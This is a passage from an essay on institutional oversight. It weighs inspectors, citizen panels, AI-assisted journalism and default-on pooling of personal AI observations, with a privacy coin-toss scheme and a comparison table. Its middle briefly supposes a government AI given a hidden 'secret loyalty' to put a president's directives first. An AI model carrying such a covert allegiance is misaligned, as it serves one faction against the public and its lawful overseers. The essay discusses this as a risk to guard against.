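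The project recovered very little of the money. A few deputies gave money back, including one who had claimed for beer in Las Vegas, but most of the complaints don't seem to have led to repayment. Rosie then began posting suspicious claims on Twitter, where anyone could question the deputy responsible. Finding suspicious claims now took very little effort, but it was still up to the Chamber to act on them, and that meant disciplining its own members.

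CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, built a tool that starts with reporters instead. Its Digital Democracy database, launched in 2024, transcribes the state legislature's public hearings and links what legislators say to their votes and donors. AI looks for unusual patterns and sends reporters tip sheets about them. CalMatters used the database to review more than a million votes by sitting legislators since 2017 and found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time. Many bills had died because legislators didn't vote, which has the same effect as voting "no" but leaves no record of opposition.

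No single hearing would have revealed this, and few readers would have counted the missing votes themselves. But a reporter still had to see why the number mattered and ask the legislators about it. Both projects also depended on records that were already public by law. When an AI company assigns 10,000 chips to its chief executive's private project, nobody publishes a record, like an expense claim, that the same software could analyze.

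Courts and legislatures can demand more information, but they may not understand it. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI could help judges and members of Congress question a huge technical record directly, including the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", far more than a few committees could examine by hand.

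Caputo also proposes two rules that would give these watchers something to examine. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, its tests and every version. If an update changed a system enough to amend the rule it applied, the agency would have to follow the same legal process as for rewriting the rule. The popular president could then not quietly instruct the civil service's AI to put his directives first, though he could still do it openly. A secret loyalty that nobody at the agency knew about would not appear in the file.

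Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical, more general tool for open-source intelligence (OSINT), or research using publicly available sources. A reader could click on any public statement and get a short report on the speaker's likely motives, based on financial disclosures, past behaviour and other public information. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users, at least at first, because such tools may need a lot of time and computing power. The public would benefit mostly through these organisations, for example by reading better news.

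Such tools would be weakest where the watchers most need them because, as Forethought accepts, the most important situations often involve the most hidden information. People who knew software was studying their disclosures would also be more careful about what they disclosed.

### An assistant that watches by default

Personal AIs could fill part of this gap, because they see things that never reach a public record, such as a rejected loan or a strange change to a government form. If every assistant checked for signs of abuse unless its user switched this off, and sent what it found to a common pool, the monitoring wouldn't depend on people being curious or public-spirited.

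People tend to stick with the default. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension savings plan unless they opted out. Among employees hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up themselves, 49% were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Most of the automatically enrolled savers also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although hardly anyone had chosen that combination before.

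This would help with the biased bank. A test needs about 400 applications from each group to detect the gap between approval rates of 50% and 40%. If 5,000 people from each group apply in a year and 3% of them volunteer their results, the pool has only 150 from each, which is too few. If sharing is automatic and 80% leave it on, the pool has 4,000 from each.

A default pension is easier to leave in place because the money belongs to the saver. People may feel differently about an assistant that reports on their lives for the good of society. A default can also collect a million loan decisions from people who have forgotten they agreed to share them, but it can't make those people act, for example by protesting outside a parliament.

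Users enrolled in the pool by default may not have agreed to it at all. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the website company Planet49, that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent to tracking cookies. In Europe, a pool that relied on users' consent would probably have to ask them first, and would then lose most of the advantage of a default. A legislature could authorise the pool instead, but a law that makes everyone's assistant report to a central body should worry anyone who is afraid of power concentration.

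Statisticians have an old technique that protects people's privacy in a pool like this. Before reporting whether the bank approved a loan, the assistant tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the assistant reports the truth. If it lands tails, the assistant tosses again and reports "approved" or "rejected" at random. Nobody who sees one person's report can tell whether it is true. But if the real approval rate is r, the share of reports that read "approved" will be close to

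r/2 + 1/4,

so an analyst can work backwards to r. The bank's 50% and 40% become 50% and 45%. Since the gap is half as wide, the test needs about four times as many applications, or 1,600 from each group. The automatic pool still has plenty, while the volunteers' pool is even further from having enough.

The same technique would hide a single witness's report. If only one assistant in 10,000 saw evidence of a secret loyalty, the coin tosses would still produce about 2,500 false reports, and one more would not be noticeable. Pooling can find a pattern in many people's ordinary experiences, but an engineer who is the only one to have seen something serious still needs a whistleblower's protection.

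### What exists so far

The closest thing to default-on monitoring today is Google's earthquake warning system, which combines readings from the motion sensors in Android phones to detect shaking and warn people nearby. Most owners have never thought about it. The system has detected thousands of earthquakes, but it badly underestimated the ones that struck Turkey in February 2023. The BBC reported in 2025 that Google had sent only 469 of its most urgent warnings for the first of them, although about 10 million people were close enough to have received one. In 2023, Google had said the system performed well, and outsiders couldn't easily check because Google had the data.

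Unlike earthquakes, people plotting to abuse power would try to avoid detection. The owner of a pool of reports about suspected abuses could change what counted as suspicious, and a plotter could fill the pool with reports from invented users. A government that seized it would have a record of what millions of people's assistants had noticed. To reduce that danger, assistants could send answers only to questions published in advance, and several independent organisations could each hold part of the data. Forethought's series includes related ideas, such as trusted intermediaries that check sensitive information without passing it on, and "structured transparency" that lets people hold institutions to account without exposing their secrets.

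These tools are still sketches. Forethought thinks current models could support basic versions of its forecasting and scenario tools, and it suggests modest first steps for the research tool, such as a browser extension or a newsletter. It also warns that all three could help people with bad intentions at least as much as everyone else. Nobody appears to have built a civic monitor that pools what personal AIs see.

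Researchers at New York University organized a smaller pool of volunteers through Ad Observer, a browser extension that let Facebook users share the political advertisements they saw. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts, saying it had to protect people's privacy, although the volunteers had chosen to take part. The researchers needed Facebook's permission to study Facebook. A pool of personal AIs would need the same kind of permission from the companies that run them, unless a law guaranteed access.

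The four designs could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. For instance, a journalist can publish what a dismissed inspector found, and an inspector can use a pool of loan decisions to choose which bank to visit.

| Design | Who pays | What it can see | Who must respond | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and random audits | Taxpayers, or companies through a fee | Whatever the law opens to them, including abuses nobody has complained about | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Budget cuts, dismissals, auditors who want to please the company, or a loyalty too well hidden to recognise |
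| Citizens chosen by lottery | Governments, parliaments or foundations | What experts and officials show them | The government or parliament they advise | Few people accept, a biased briefing misleads them, or officials ignore them |
| Professionals with AI tools | Readers, donors and taxpayers | Public records, plus whatever courts and legislatures can demand | Courts, legislatures and voters | The records stay secret, the money runs out, or institutions won't discipline their own members |
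| Personal AIs that pool their findings | AI companies, users or a public fund | Patterns in many people's experiences | Regulators and courts | Users switch it off, fake reports fill it, or its owner misuses it |
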